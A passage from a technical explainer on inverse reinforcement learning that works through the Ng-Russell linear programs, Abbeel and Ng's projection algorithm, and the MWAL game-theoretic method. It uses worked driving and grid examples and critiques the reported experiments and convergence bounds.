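In the procedure Fischer describes, the user first computes Vᵢ for each feature, which is the value the demonstrator's policy would have if that feature alone were the reward. Since value is linear in the reward, the demonstrator's value under any weights is α₁V₁ + … + α_dV_d, and each gap is a weighted sum of known numbers. There are too many states to write down every constraint, so the user samples a finite set of states. The weights must lie between −1 and 1.

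A second difficulty is that a short list of features can't express every reward, so there may be no weights except zero that make the demonstrator optimal everywhere. Ng and Russell therefore replace the strict optimality condition with a penalty. A gap of x counts as x if it is positive and as 2x if it is negative. The factor of 2 is heuristic. The program stays linear because the penalised gap is the smaller of x and 2x, and the auxiliary variables handle minimums.

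The relaxed program can return a reward that is inconsistent with the demonstrator's actions even when a consistent one exists. Suppose one choice of weights gives gaps of 3, 1 and −0.5 in three sampled states, and another gives 1, 1 and 0.5. The negative gap is doubled, so the first scores 3 + 1 − 1 = 3 and the second scores 2.5. The program picks the first, under which the demonstrator's action in the third state is wrong.

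The preference for wide gaps can also get the sign of a weight wrong. Return to the driver in the slow lane, whose true weights were 0.4 on speed and −0.6 on closeness. The fast lane has more of both features. Starting in the slow lane, this driver's feature expectations are 6 for speed and 1 for closeness. Starting in the fast lane and moving over at once, they are 6.3 and 1.4. With a weight of α₁ on speed and α₂ on closeness, the gap is

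−0.3α₁ − 0.4α₂

whichever lane the driver is in. The true weights give a gap of 0.12, but the program maximises the gap and returns (−1, −1), with a gap of 0.7. Under this reward the driver dislikes speed as much as closeness. On an empty road, where closeness is zero in both lanes, a planner using it would crawl along in the slow lane while the real driver would take the fast one.

The mistake arises because the program treats everything that comes with the chosen action as something the driver wants. A designer who knows that speed is good can require a non-negative weight on it, but the answer is then (0, −1), which describes a driver who doesn't care about speed. Sampling more varied states helps more. If the sample includes enough stretches of empty road where the driver speeds up, a negative weight on speed lowers the program's objective more than it raises it.

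### Tests on known maps

Ng and Russell's first experiment used a 5×5 grid. Shaz-5's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a public reimplementation of the paper's tests, describes an agent that starts in the lower-left square and heads for the upper-right square, where it remains. The agent can move in the four compass directions, but 30% of the time it moves in a random direction instead. Shaz-5 reports that the learned reward closely approximates the true one, but gives no number. The Gradient notes that only one state in this example carries a reward, and that the learned reward becomes simpler as the penalty weight λ rises. Because the penalty favours rewards of exactly this form, success here is weak evidence that the method can recover rewards spread over many states.

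Ng and Russell tested the feature version on the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car has to reach the top of a hill. The true reward is −1 per step until the car gets there. The state consists of position and velocity, both continuous, but they built the learned reward from 26 bell-shaped features of position alone. Shaz-5 reports that the learned reward captures the structure of the true one, but again gives no measure of accuracy.

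Zhu and colleagues do give numbers. Their grid has 16×16 squares, and the agent can go left, right, up or down, or stay. On each step there is a 10% chance of a move drawn at random from these five. They gave the program the optimal policy for all 256 squares and set λ = 2 and Rmax = 100. The results were:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity between the true and the learned reward | 0.85 |
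| Squares where the optimal actions under the two rewards match | 94% |
| Computing time on a desktop processor | 1.65 seconds |

Cosine similarity treats each reward map as an arrow in a space with one dimension per square and measures how closely the two arrows point the same way. It is 1 if one map is a positive multiple of the other. Zhu and colleagues write that a random reward should score around 0, which holds if positive and negative rewards are equally common, but the score depends on the scale. They display both maps on a scale from 0 to 1, and two unrelated maps of random numbers spread evenly over that range have a similarity of about 0.75. If the true map is 1 in a tenth of the squares and 0 in the rest, such a random map scores about 0.27 against it. It's hard to know how good 0.85 is without a baseline measured on the same map.

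The measure also changes when rewards differ in ways that don't affect behaviour. In the two-state world, the learned reward (−1, 1) gives the right policy for both people, but its similarity is 0.71 to (0, 1) and only 0.05 to (0.9, 1). *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) compares the linear program with other methods using the correlation coefficient, which ignores added constants and positive scaling. The correlation would be 1 in both cases. This is better for judging reuse in the same environment, but it doesn't show how different the two people's preferences are.

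The constraints nearly guarantee the 94% match, so it isn't a good measure of accuracy. The program received the right action for every square and had to return a reward under which those actions are optimal. Apart from rounding errors, a mismatch can occur only where the learned reward makes another action equally good and the planner picks that one. Such ties are common on grids, where going up and then right is often as good as going right and then up. So the planner broke ties differently on about 15 of the 256 squares. Actions that tie under the learned reward may not tie under the true one, so the resulting policy could lose true reward. Zhu and colleagues don't report how much it would lose.

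The speed is more convincing. The program has 2,560 inequality constraints at this size, which is small for a modern solver, and it would run faster still if the solver exploited the many zeros in the transition matrices. Zhu and colleagues believe that other inverse reinforcement learning algorithms generally take minutes on grids of this size, but they didn't run any for comparison.

Because the problem is convex, a solver finds a global optimum rather than getting stuck at a local one. Zhu and colleagues stress this for neuroscience and psychology, where researchers base further analyses on their estimate of an animal's rewards, so a method that gave a different answer on every run would be a serious problem. But convexity doesn't guarantee a unique answer. In the three-state example with λ = 1.5, the rewards (−1, −1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) score equally well, so two solvers could return different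 ones.

A test on one map with one value of λ can show that the program runs, that it is fast, and that it can return a reward resembling the true one, but not how often it does so. Estimating that would require many maps, some with a single goal and some with rewards spread widely, and a range of λ values, since the recovered reward can change abruptly when λ changes slightly.

### Inconsistent behaviour

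All these tests used a demonstrator who was optimal everywhere. But Martin's lecture slides on inverse reinforcement learning point out that people solve the same problem in different ways, and that even one person isn't always consistent.

Suppose someone carries water from a well to a house. The model has two states, the well and the house, and the person can stay or walk to the other place. They always walk. This is optimal in both states only if each is at least as valuable as the other, so their values must be equal, and therefore their rewards are too. All the gaps are zero, and for any positive λ the program returns the zero reward. The person has a clear purpose, but the model leaves out whether the bucket is full. If the state recorded this, one reward could explain the whole trip.

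A single slip can have the same effect. Suppose there are a hundred rooms, each with a direct door to every other. A person always goes to room 100 and stays there, except that from room 1 they mistakenly go to room 2. For the slip to be optimal, room 2 must be at least as valuable as room 100, but the person's choices in every other room require the reverse. The two rooms must therefore be equally valuable, so in every room the person's action ties with an alternative. The total gap is zero under every feasible reward, and the program returns zero, although 99 of the 100 choices lead to room 100.

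The *Reinforcement Learning Journal Club* slides list as a limitation that the program is infeasible, or feasible only at zero, when the demonstrator is strongly suboptimal. Since the zero reward always satisfies the constraints, the solver returns a reward of zero in every state rather than reporting infeasibility. A λ that is too large gives the same result. To tell the two causes apart, the user can set λ to zero and solve again. If the best total gap is still zero, no reward in the feasible set separates the demonstrator's policy from the alternatives, and a smaller λ won't help.

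Softening the optimality condition helps when the demonstrator makes isolated mistakes. In the hundred rooms, the feature version with one feature per room and γ = 0.9 can choose a reward that loses 4 points in room 1 and gains 2 in each of the other 99. This reward is highest in room 100. In *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Dong (2026) takes a similar approach, giving each state-action pair a slack variable, a non-negative number that measures how far the reward violates the condition there. The result is a convex quadratic program, which standard solvers also handle. It keeps the demonstrator's values as variables tied to the reward by linear equations, so there's no need to invert a matrix first.

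A soft penalty helps less with the water carrier, who is switching between goals rather than making mistakes. For this case, Zhu and colleagues split the recorded behaviour into segments, one for each subgoal, and find a separate reward for each. Within a segment, they apply the optimality condition only to the states the demonstrator visited. They cut the transition matrices down to those states and rescale each row so that its probabilities sum to one. If an action would always lead outside the visited states, they treat it as staying in the current state.

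This repair also removes the need for a full policy, because the program uses only the recorded actions. But each segment's program compares the demonstrator's route only with other moves among the same squares, so it can't detect whether the demonstrator passed up something attractive just off the path.

Zhu and colleagues tested the repair on a "greedy snake" that chases a reward around a 48×48 grid. Only one square has a reward at a time, and when the snake collects it, a new one appears at a random square. Moves have the same 10% chance of going in a random direction. The record contains 2,022 actions and 48 changes of the reward's location, or about 42 actions per segment. With λ = 0.5 and Rmax = 100, the square with the largest learned reward was the true location in every segment, and the optimal actions under the learned rewards matched 94% of the snake's. The computation took 432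 milliseconds in total, or about 9 per segment.

The snake test is easier than it sounds, because Zhu and colleagues gave the program the times at which the reward moved. Each segment ends when the snake reaches the reward, so a rule that simply picks the last square of each segment should locate the rewards just as well without any optimisation. They say they assumed known split points only for convenience, and that in practice other methods could find them, for example by detecting abrupt changes in behaviour. With an animal, finding those points may be the hard part. A segment that runs past one goal towards the next contains the same kind of conflict that produced the blank map, and the snake test doesn't measure how well the method works on such segments.

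## Learning from sampled trajectories by matching features

An observer who has only recordings of someone's behaviour can't write down the optimality condition from the previous two sections, because it requires the demonstrator's action in every state. The observer can still estimate how much of each feature the demonstrator collects. With m recorded runs, the estimate is

μ̂E = (1/m) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ in run i)

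This estimate adds up the discounted features along each run and averages the totals over the runs. A policy's value is w·μ(π), so these k averages are enough to estimate the demonstrator's value under any reward weights. Each recording cuts off an infinite sum, but discounting makes the missing part small. Abbeel and Ng point out that the error is at most ε if the recording lasts until γᵗ has fallen to ε(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 and an error of at most 0.1, this takes 44 steps.

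### Ng and Russell's trajectory algorithm

The third algorithm in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* compares the demonstrator with whole policies instead of single actions. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, set it out as pseudocode. It starts with a list that contains one random policy and repeats three steps:

1. Solve a linear program for the weights, each between −1 and 1, that give the demonstrator the largest total margin over the policies on the list. A negative margin counts double, as in Ng and Russell's feature version.
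2. Compute the best policy for the resulting reward.
3. If this policy beats the demonstrator by no more than a small tolerance, return the reward. Otherwise add the policy to the list and start again.

The margins compare values from the starting state only.

In Choi and Kim's pseudocode, the loop ends when the demonstrator's value minus the new policy's value is at most ε. But the new policy is the best one for the current reward, so apart from sampling error this difference is never above zero. Taken literally, the rule would always end the loop after one round, so step 3 above reverses the subtraction. The Gradient's version instead stops after a large number of rounds.

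In the driving example, the demonstrator stays in the slow lane, with feature expectations (6, 1) for speed and closeness. The only alternatives here are the fast lane, with (9, 5), and staying parked off the road, with (0, 0). If the list starts with parking, the demonstrator's margin is 6α₁ + α₂, and the program returns the weights (1, 1). Under these weights the fast lane has a value of 14 and the slow lane only 7, so the fast lane joins the list. The margins are now 6α₁ + α₂ and −3α₁ − 4α₂. The program returns (1, −1), which makes the slow lane the best policy, and the loop stops.

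The program in the previous section returned (−1, −1) for the same driver, which wrongly implies that the driver disliked speed. Here the signs are right, because the list includes parking, and a driver who disliked both features would have stayed parked. The proportions are still wrong, since the true weights are 0.4 and −0.6. On the quieter road at night, where closeness in the fast lane drops to 0.4 per step, the learned weights make both lanes worth 5. A planner might then pick the fast lane, which is worth 1.2 to the driver, over the other lane, which is worth 1.8.

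Ng and Russell tested the algorithm on a continuous version of their grid. The agent can be anywhere in a square with sides of length 1, and each action moves it 0.2 in the intended direction, plus some noise. As in their other grid, only one corner is rewarded. The true reward is 1 in a square with sides of 0.2 at that corner and 0 everywhere else. The algorithm represented the reward with two-dimensional bell-shaped features and found reasonable solutions.

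Lecture slides from Brown University describe the algorithm as an important first step but not very practical or efficient. Every round requires solving a full planning problem, and the only sure limit on the number of rounds is a cap that the user sets.

### The projection algorithm

Abbeel and Ng kept the loop but no longer required it to find the true reward. Their first version, called max-margin, chooses the weights that maximise the demonstrator's smallest margin over the policies on the list. It limits the length of the weight vector, √(w₁² + … + wₖ²), to 1, which makes the problem quadratic rather than linear. A support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap, solves the same problem.

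The projection algorithm is simpler and needs no such solver. It treats the feature expectations of each policy as a point in a space with k dimensions, and moves a point μ̄ towards the demonstrator's point μE:

1. Choose any policy and set μ̄ to its feature expectations.
2. Set the weights to w = μE − μ̄. If the length of w is at most ε, stop.
3. Compute the best policy for the reward w·φ, and its feature expectations μ.
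4. Draw the line through μ̄ and μ, move μ̄ to the point on it nearest to μE, and return to step 2.

The move in step 4 has a simple formula. The new point is μ̄ + a(μ − μ̄), with

a = (μ − μ̄)·(μE − μ̄) / ‖μ − μ̄‖²

where ‖…‖ is the length of a vector. If μE is exact, a lies between 0 and 1 and is the probability that the mixed policy gives to the new policy. Every position of μ̄ therefore belongs to a mixed policy that the agent can actually carry out.

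The point gets closer to μE in each round because the policy from step 3 goes at least as far in that direction as the demonstrator's policy does. Otherwise, the demonstrator's policy would have scored better.

With the same three driving policies and parking as the start, the algorithm needs two rounds:

| Round | Weights on speed and closeness | Best policy | Mixed policy afterwards | Distance to μE |
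|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 1) | Fast lane | 44% parked, 56% fast lane | 2.04 |
| 2 | (0.99, −1.78) | Slow lane | 100% slow lane | 0 |

The first weights reward closeness, which the driver dislikes. They do so because the demonstrator has more closeness than a parked car.

The final weights have the right signs, but they make the fast lane and parking both worth zero. The tie arises because each move leaves w perpendicular to the line through the old μ̄ and the new policy's feature expectations, which gives both points the same value. The driver's true rewards are 0.6 for the fast lane and 0 for parking. If the slow lane closed, a planner that used the learned weights might leave the car parked.

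In general the algorithm ends with a list of policies, and Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to use it. The agent can follow the mixed policy, which requires at most k + 1 of the listed policies. Its features match the demonstrator's on average, but single runs may look nothing like a demonstration. After round 1 above, for instance, 44% of trips would never begin. Or the designer can look through the policies and pick one that seems acceptable.

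### The two-sided bound

Suppose a policy's feature expectations lie within ε of the demonstrator's. Then for any weights w of length at most 1,

|w·μ(π) − w·μE| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μE‖

≤ 1·ε = ε

The first line is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality: the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, so the length of the weight vector is also at most 1.

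The absolute value on the left makes the bound two-sided, so the learned policy can't do much worse or much better than the demonstrator. Suppose someone with true weights 0.4 and −0.6 drives in the fast lane out of habit. They get 0.6, although the slow lane would give them 1.8. With ε = 0.1, the learned policy is worth between 0.5 and 0.7 to them.

Abbeel and Ng's theorem gives only a lower bound on performance, and they describe the result as performance "comparable to or better than" the demonstrator's. This is true of the list of policies, because for any allowed weights, at least one policy on it is no more than ε worse than the demonstrator and may be much better. If the search for the habitual driver had started from the slow lane, the list would include a policy worth 1.8. But nothing in the demonstrations indicates that the designer should choose that policy, so any improvement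 depends on the designer's judgement.

### Tests on a grid and a simulated road

Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithm on grids of 128×128 squares with γ = 0.99. The agent tried to move in one of the four compass directions, and 30% of attempts resulted in a random move. Each grid was divided into 64 regions of 16×16 squares. Each region had its own feature and a 10% chance of carrying a positive reward, so a typical map had about six rewarded regions. The demonstrator followed the optimal policy. Given the demonstrator's exact feature expectations, the max-margin and projection versions of the algorithm converged at similar rates, with projection slightly faster on average over 40 runs.

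They then varied the number of recorded trajectories from 1 to 100,000 and averaged the results over 20 maps. For comparison they ran three methods that copy actions directly:

- One repeats the demonstrator's action in any square where it has seen the demonstrator, and acts at random elsewhere.
- One always takes the demonstrator's most common action in the current region.
- One picks actions at random, in the proportions the demonstrator used in that region.

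Abbeel and Ng plot the results without stating values. Feature matching came close to the demonstrator's performance after only a few trajectories, far fewer than the copying methods needed. The two region-based methods did better than square-by-square copying at first but never reached the demonstrator's level, because a good route requires different actions within one region. Feature matching needed even fewer trajectories when Abbeel and Ng specified in advance which regions carried rewards.

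The comparison somewhat favours feature matching. The algorithm had the exact transition probabilities and an exact planner, while the copying methods had only the recorded behaviour. Abbeel and Ng also scored the best policy on the algorithm's list, which they could identify only because they knew the true reward. A user without that knowledge might have to use the mixed policy, whose value is an average over the list and so can't exceed that of the best policy. Still, the advantage with few trajectories makes sense, because a few runs can give a fair estimate of how often someone visits 64 regions, even though they pass through only a small part of a grid with 16,384 squares.

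The second test used a simulated highway. The car travels at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other cars, and can steer into any of three lanes or off the road on either side. Fifteen features record which of these five positions the car is in and how far away the nearest car in its lane is. Abbeel or Ng drove in each of five styles for two minutes, or 1,200 time steps. The algorithm then ran for 30 rounds, and they picked a policy by inspection. The results for collisions were:

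| Style | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, learned policy | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.08 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.23 |
| Right lane, but leave the road to avoid cars | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.11 |
| Off the road on the right, but return to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.11 |
| Middle lane, ignore other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.01 |

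The learned policies reproduced dangerous driving as readily as safe driving, and in the second style the learned policy hit cars slightly more often than the demonstrator. The policies matched other features less closely. In that same style, the demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learned policy spent 32%.

Abbeel and Ng say that the weights generally make intuitive sense, though their theory doesn't guarantee this. The last two demonstrators collided equally often, one on purpose and one through indifference, but the weights on collisions differ between them.

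However, each weight in the projection algorithm is the demonstrator's feature expectation minus that of the current mixed policy, so it would be a mistake to read the weights as preferences. The published weights fit this description. For every style, the five position weights add up to zero, apart from rounding, as expected for differences between two sets of percentages that each total 100.

The weights for the middle-lane driver are −0.51 on the right lane and −0.28 on the left. Read as differences between the driver's lane use and the mixed policy's, they mean that the mixed policy spent 51% of its time in the right lane and 28% in the left, while the driver was in neither. The driver was simply told to stay in the middle, so this reading fits better than treating the weights as preferences, which would mean that the driver dislikes the right lane almost twice as much as the left.

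### How many rounds it takes

Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions stop after a number of rounds of order

k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1 − γ)ε))

For a fixed tolerance and discount factor, the bound on the number of rounds grows like k log k, where k is the number of features. The sufficient number of trajectories grows at the same rate. For MWAL, the method in the next section, the bound on the number of rounds grows only like log k.

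The proof gives a pessimistic bound on the number of rounds. It shows that, as long as the distance to μE is above ε, each round multiplies that distance by at most √k/√(k + (1 − γ)²ε²), which is barely below 1. For 64 features and a target distance of 0.04, measured after multiplying all feature expectations by 1 − γ so that they lie between 0 and 1, the bound is about 420,000 rounds. Abbeel and Ng's plot of convergence on the grid covers 30 rounds, and its distance axis goes up only to 0.04.

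*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) gives a sharper analysis, based on the set of all feature expectations that mixed policies can reach. This set is a polytope, a many-sided solid with flat faces, and each of its corners belongs to a deterministic policy. The goal is to find the point of the polytope nearest to μE. Computing that point directly is infeasible because m states with n actions each allow nᵐ deterministic policies.

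The Frank-Wolfe method, published in 1956, avoids this difficulty. To minimise a function over a polytope, it finds the corner furthest in the direction where the function falls fastest, moves part of the way towards that corner, and repeats. Here the function is half the squared distance to μE, which falls fastest in the direction w = μE − μ̄. The corner furthest in that direction belongs to the best policy for the reward w·φ, so an ordinary planner can find it without listing the others. The projection algorithm takes exactly these steps. Known results about Frank-Wolfe therefore give a bound on the number of iterations of order k/((1 − γ)²ε²), without the logarithmic factor in Abbeel and Ng's bound.

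Zahavy and colleagues also add a correction for when μE is estimated from data. An estimate from a few trajectories may lie outside the polytope, where no policy can match it. The formula for a can then give a number above 1, so the algorithm must keep a between 0 and 1.

The analysis also explains why the basic algorithm can be slow. The algorithm has no step that removes a policy, so it can only reduce the probability of a bad early choice by adding other policies. Suppose the driver tosses a coin before each trip to choose between the fast and the slow lane, which gives feature expectations of (7.5, 3). The exact answer gives parking a probability of zero. If the algorithm starts from parking, it still gives parking a probability of 22% after one round, 17% after two and 15% after three.

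Zahavy and colleagues therefore use a variant of Frank-Wolfe with "away steps", which can take probability directly from a bad policy. In the coin-toss example, an away step in round 3 reduces the probability of parking to 11% instead of 15%. Halving the tolerance quadruples the standard bound on the number of rounds, but adds only a fixed number of rounds to the bound with away steps. The version with away steps also outperformed the basic one in their experiments.

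That fixed number can still be large. The squared distance shrinks at least as fast as exp(−ρt/2) after t rounds, with

ρ = C²(1 − γ)²/(4k)

Here C is the smallest distance between a face of the polytope and the corners that aren't on it. If some policies have nearly the same feature expectations, C may be tiny and the guarantee weak. In that case, the standard bound may be better for a loose tolerance.

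### Learning from a fixed dataset

In each round, these algorithms compute an optimal policy, which requires transition probabilities or a simulator. Sometimes researchers have only a fixed dataset and can't try actions missing from it. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) applies linear programming to this offline problem and uses human feedback as well as demonstrations.

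In the driving example, the alternative of parking ruled out a dislike of speed. If no recorded driver parked, the data alone wouldn't show what parking leads to, so an algorithm would have to assume something about it or leave it out of the comparison. Feedback can partly make up for this, because someone who compares two recorded trips gives evidence about the reward even if the dataset shows nothing about a third option. But this feedback doesn't show where an untried action leads, so a planner could still misjudge that action even with the correct reward.

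## The multiplicative-weights method

A policy that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations also matches the demonstrator's faults. Syed and Schapire look instead for the policy with the largest guaranteed advantage over the demonstrator. They assume only that the true reward weights are non-negative and sum to one, so the policy has to do well under every such choice of weights.

### The game

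Syed and Schapire treat this as a game between two players. The learner picks a policy π, which may be mixed, and an adversary picks the weights w. The learner's payoff is

w·μ(π) − w·μE

which is the value of the policy minus the value of the demonstrator's policy under those weights. The learner wants this to be large and the adversary wants it to be small. The game value is the most the learner can guarantee:

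v* = max over π of min over w of [w·μ(π) − w·μE]

The true weights are one of the adversary's options, so a policy that achieves v* is worth at least v* more than the demonstrator's. The adversary minimizes the policy's advantage by putting all the weight on the feature where the policy compares worst with the demonstrator. So v* is the largest margin by which a policy can beat the demonstrator on every feature at once.

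The game value is never negative. Syed and colleagues give the simplest reason, which is that the learner could pick the demonstrator's own policy and get a payoff of zero whatever the weights. But in the 2007 version the learner can only mix deterministic policies, and the demonstrator might choose actions at random at every step. For this case Syed and Schapire use von Neumann's minimax theorem, under which the game value stays the same if the adversary chooses first. Once the adversary has fixed the weights, the learner faces an ordinary MDP with a known reward. Every such MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, which does at least as well as the demonstrator's policy.

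Take an invented example with two features, γ = 0.9 and only three deterministic policies. The demonstrator's feature expectations are (4, 5).

| Policy | Feature expectations | Lead over the demonstrator | Smaller lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (9, 2) | (5, −3) | −3 |
| b | (2, 9) | (−2, 4) | −2 |
| c | (6, 6) | (2, 1) | 1 |

Policy c alone guarantees a lead of 1. The learner can do better by following c with probability 6/7 and b with probability 1/7, which gives an average lead of 10/7, or about 1.43, on both features. No other mix guarantees more, because if the adversary picks the weights (3/7, 4/7), b and c both lead by 10/7 and a leads by only 3/7. So v* = 10/7.

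This guarantee holds on average over the random choice of policy. The agent follows b one time in seven, and if only the first feature matters, b earns 2 while the demonstrator earns 4. Syed and Schapire note that at least one policy in the mix must meet the guarantee by itself, but which one depends on the unknown weights: it is c if only the first feature matters and b if only the second does.

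Syed (2010) explains in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* that the best mix also depends on the units of the features. Suppose the designer halves every value of the second feature, as if switching to a larger unit. A lead on that feature then counts for half as much, and the best mix gives b a probability of 3/11 instead of 1/7. The weights must sum to one whatever the units, so the choice of units limits how much one feature can matter relative to another.

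### The algorithm

The usual way to solve a game like this is to write down the payoff for every pair of choices and solve a linear program. Here the payoff table has a row for each feature and a column for each deterministic policy. Even a grid of 25 squares with four actions has 4²⁵ deterministic policies, about a thousand trillion.

MWAL applies a multiplicative-weights algorithm for large games that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1999. It doesn't require the whole table, only the best policy for given weights, which an ordinary planner can find. Syed compares it with fictitious play, an older method in which each player responds to the average of the other's past choices. Fictitious play also avoids the table, but its convergence theorem gives no upper bound on the number of rounds.

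The user chooses a number of rounds T and sets

β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T))

where k is the number of features. Every feature starts with a weight of 1. Each round then has four steps:

1. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one.
2. Compute the best policy for the reward w·φ.
3. Compute the feature expectations μ of that policy.
4. Multiply the weight of each feature i by β raised to the power Gᵢ, where Gᵢ = ((1 − γ)(μᵢ − μ̂E,ᵢ) + 2)/4.

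After T rounds, MWAL returns the mixed policy that gives each round's policy a probability of 1/T.

Step 4 carries out the adversary's side of the game. Since β is below 1, a larger Gᵢ shrinks the weight more. Features on which the current policy leads the demonstrator therefore lose weight relative to features on which it trails, and the next policy has to do better on the latter. Syed and Schapire assume features between −1 and 1, so the formula for Gᵢ rescales the lead to lie between 0 and 1, as the proof requires. The added 2 does not affect the normalised weights, because it shrinks all the weights by the same factor.

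### Three rounds by hand

The 2008 paper by Syed and colleagues leaves out the rescaling and multiplies each weight by β raised to the power μᵢ − μ̂E,ᵢ. This is easier to follow by hand. With β = 0.8, the three-policy example starts like this:

| Round | Weights | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c | Best policy | Weights multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | c | 0.64 and 0.80 |
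| 2 | (0.44, 0.56) | 5.1 | 5.9 | 6.0 | c | 0.64 and 0.80 |
| 3 | (0.39, 0.61) | 4.7 | 6.3 | 6.0 | b | 1.56 and 0.41 |

Policy c exceeds the demonstrator by 2 on the first feature and by 1 on the second, so in round 1 the first weight shrinks by a factor of 0.8² and the second by a factor of 0.8. After two such rounds, the second feature has enough weight to make b the best policy. But b falls below the demonstrator on the first feature, so the weights shift back toward that feature, to (0.71, 0.29), and in round 4 the best policy is a.

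A β of 0.8 is too small here. If we continue, the choices c, c, b, a, b, a, b repeat every seven rounds. Mixing them equally gives a lead of 8/7 on both features, short of the possible 10/7, and more rounds don't help. With β = 0.95, the weights move in smaller steps, and the algorithm picks c six times and b once, which is exactly the solution of the game. The 2007 formula for β makes the steps smaller as the planned number of rounds grows.

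### Why the average solves the game

Neither b nor c solves the game alone, so the final round's policy is not enough in this example. (Syed proves that the last policy is enough after a sufficiently long run if every feature has a different lead in a certain best solution, but here both leads are 10/7.) The average works because the adversary's regret is at most Δ, which shrinks to zero as T grows. Regret is how much more payoff the adversary concedes per round, on average, than it would have with the best fixed weights.

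Write wₜ for the weights in round t and μₜ for the feature expectations of that round's policy. Let w̄ be the average of the weights and μ̄ the average of the feature expectations, which belongs to the returned mixed policy. Then

max over π of w̄·(μ(π) − μE) ≤ (1/T) Σ wₜ·(μₜ − μE) ≤ min over w of w·(μ̄ − μE) + Δ

The first inequality holds because the learner uses the best policy for each round's weights, which earns at least as much as using the same policy in every round. The second inequality is the regret bound.

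The left-hand side is at least v*, because no choice of weights holds the learner below v*, and the minimum on the right is at most v*, because no policy guarantees more. Both therefore lie within Δ of v*, so the mixed policy is nearly the best the learner can do, and the average weights are nearly the best the adversary can do.

### How many rounds and trajectories are enough

A real run has further sources of error. The planner may not find the best policy, and the designer's features may not describe the true reward exactly. Syed and Schapire's theorem covers these errors too. With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned policy ψ satisfies

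V(ψ) ≥ V(πE) + v* − ε

if the number of rounds T and the number of trajectories m satisfy

T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²)

m ≥ 2 ln(2k/δ) / (ε′(1 − γ))²

where ε′ is what remains of the tolerance after the other errors, divided by three:

ε′ = (ε − 2εF − εP − 2εH − 2εR/(1 − γ))/3

The symbols stand for the following:

| Error | Meaning |
|---|---|
| εP | How far each round's policy may fall short of the best policy for that round's weights |
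| εF | The largest error in any of that policy's feature expectations |
| εH | The error from cutting trajectories off after H steps, where H is at least ln(1/(εH(1 − γ)))/(1 − γ) |
| εR | The largest difference, in any state, between the true reward and the closest weighted sum of the features |

With three features, γ = 0.9, ε′ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 49,000 rounds and 96,000 trajectories. If all the other errors are zero, the total tolerance ε is 0.3, where values range from −10 to 10. Setting εP, εF and εH to 0.01 each raises ε only to 0.35, but the trajectories must then be about 70 steps long, for a total of nearly 7 million recorded steps.

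An error of εR = 0.01 in the features has a much larger effect, raising the tolerance by another 0.2. The theorem multiplies εR by 20 because the error can recur at every step and affect the values of both the learned policy and the demonstrator's policy. More data or computing time doesn't reduce this error.

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. In the three-policy example, the method reached the exact solution in seven rounds with a well-chosen β. The bound on trajectories comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average of independent samples strays from its mean. The inequality assumes nothing about the demonstrator, so the method would need far fewer recordings of someone who drives almost identically every day.

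The published number of rounds may even be too small for the proof to hold. Step 4 multiplies each lead by (1 − γ)/4, but the proof in Syed's thesis appears to undo only the factor of 1 − γ. If we include the 4, the same argument requires about 350,000 rounds in the three-feature case. The number of rounds still grows with k in the same way.

MWAL's main advantage is that its bound on the number of rounds grows as log k rather than the projection algorithm's k log k, while a round takes about as much computation in both. For the earlier example with 64 features, the MWAL formula gives about 12,000 rounds, or 84,000 with the missing factor, compared with about 420,000 for the projection algorithm. Fewer rounds also mean fewer policies in the final mix. These comparisons are between upper bounds, though, and the actual numbers of rounds may compare differently.

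The theorem also requires fewer trajectories than Abbeel and Ng's, by a factor of k for the same tolerance. After corresponding with Abbeel, Syed and Schapire believe that their analysis of the samples also applies to the projection algorithm, so they don't claim this as an advantage of their own algorithm.

### What the weights mean as a reward

MWAL's weights also define a reward, w·φ. By the argument above, the average weights approach a choice that solves

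min over w of max over π of [w·μ(π) − w·μE]

The inner maximum is how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal under the weights w. MWAL therefore tends towards a reward under which the demonstrator is closest to optimal.

In the three-policy example, these weights are (3/7, 4/7), which make the demonstrator's behaviour worth 4.57 and the best policy worth 6. With β = 0.99, the first weight eventually stays between 0.42 and 0.45, close to 3/7. Other weights make the demonstrator look worse. If only the first feature mattered, for instance, the demonstrator would get 4 when 9 was possible. But someone who cares only about the first feature and is bad at obtaining it could still behave this way, so the estimate is reasonable only if we already believe the demonstrator is fairly competent.

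When v* is zero, the weights that solve this problem make the demonstrator's policy optimal from the usual starting states. The average weights then approach a reward with this property, but it may not be the true reward. Suppose the demonstrator follows policy c, which is optimal for any first weight between 3/7 and 4/7. MWAL starts with equal weights and computes the best policy for them, which is c. This matches the demonstrator's policy, so MWAL never changes the weights and returns the ones it started with.

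The method would learn these same weights for a person whose true weights are (0.44, 0.56) and for one whose true weights are (0.56, 0.44). If c became unavailable, the first person should switch to b and the second to a, but a and b are worth the same under the learned weights.

The estimate can be even less informative if the designer doesn't know the signs of the features and includes each feature along with its negative. Equal weights on each pair cancel out, making the reward zero everywhere. This zero reward always solves the adversary's problem, and MWAL starts there because its initial weights are equal. Unlike the Ng-Russell program, MWAL doesn't favor other solutions, because its guarantee holds whichever solution the weights approach.

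### Running it without a demonstrator

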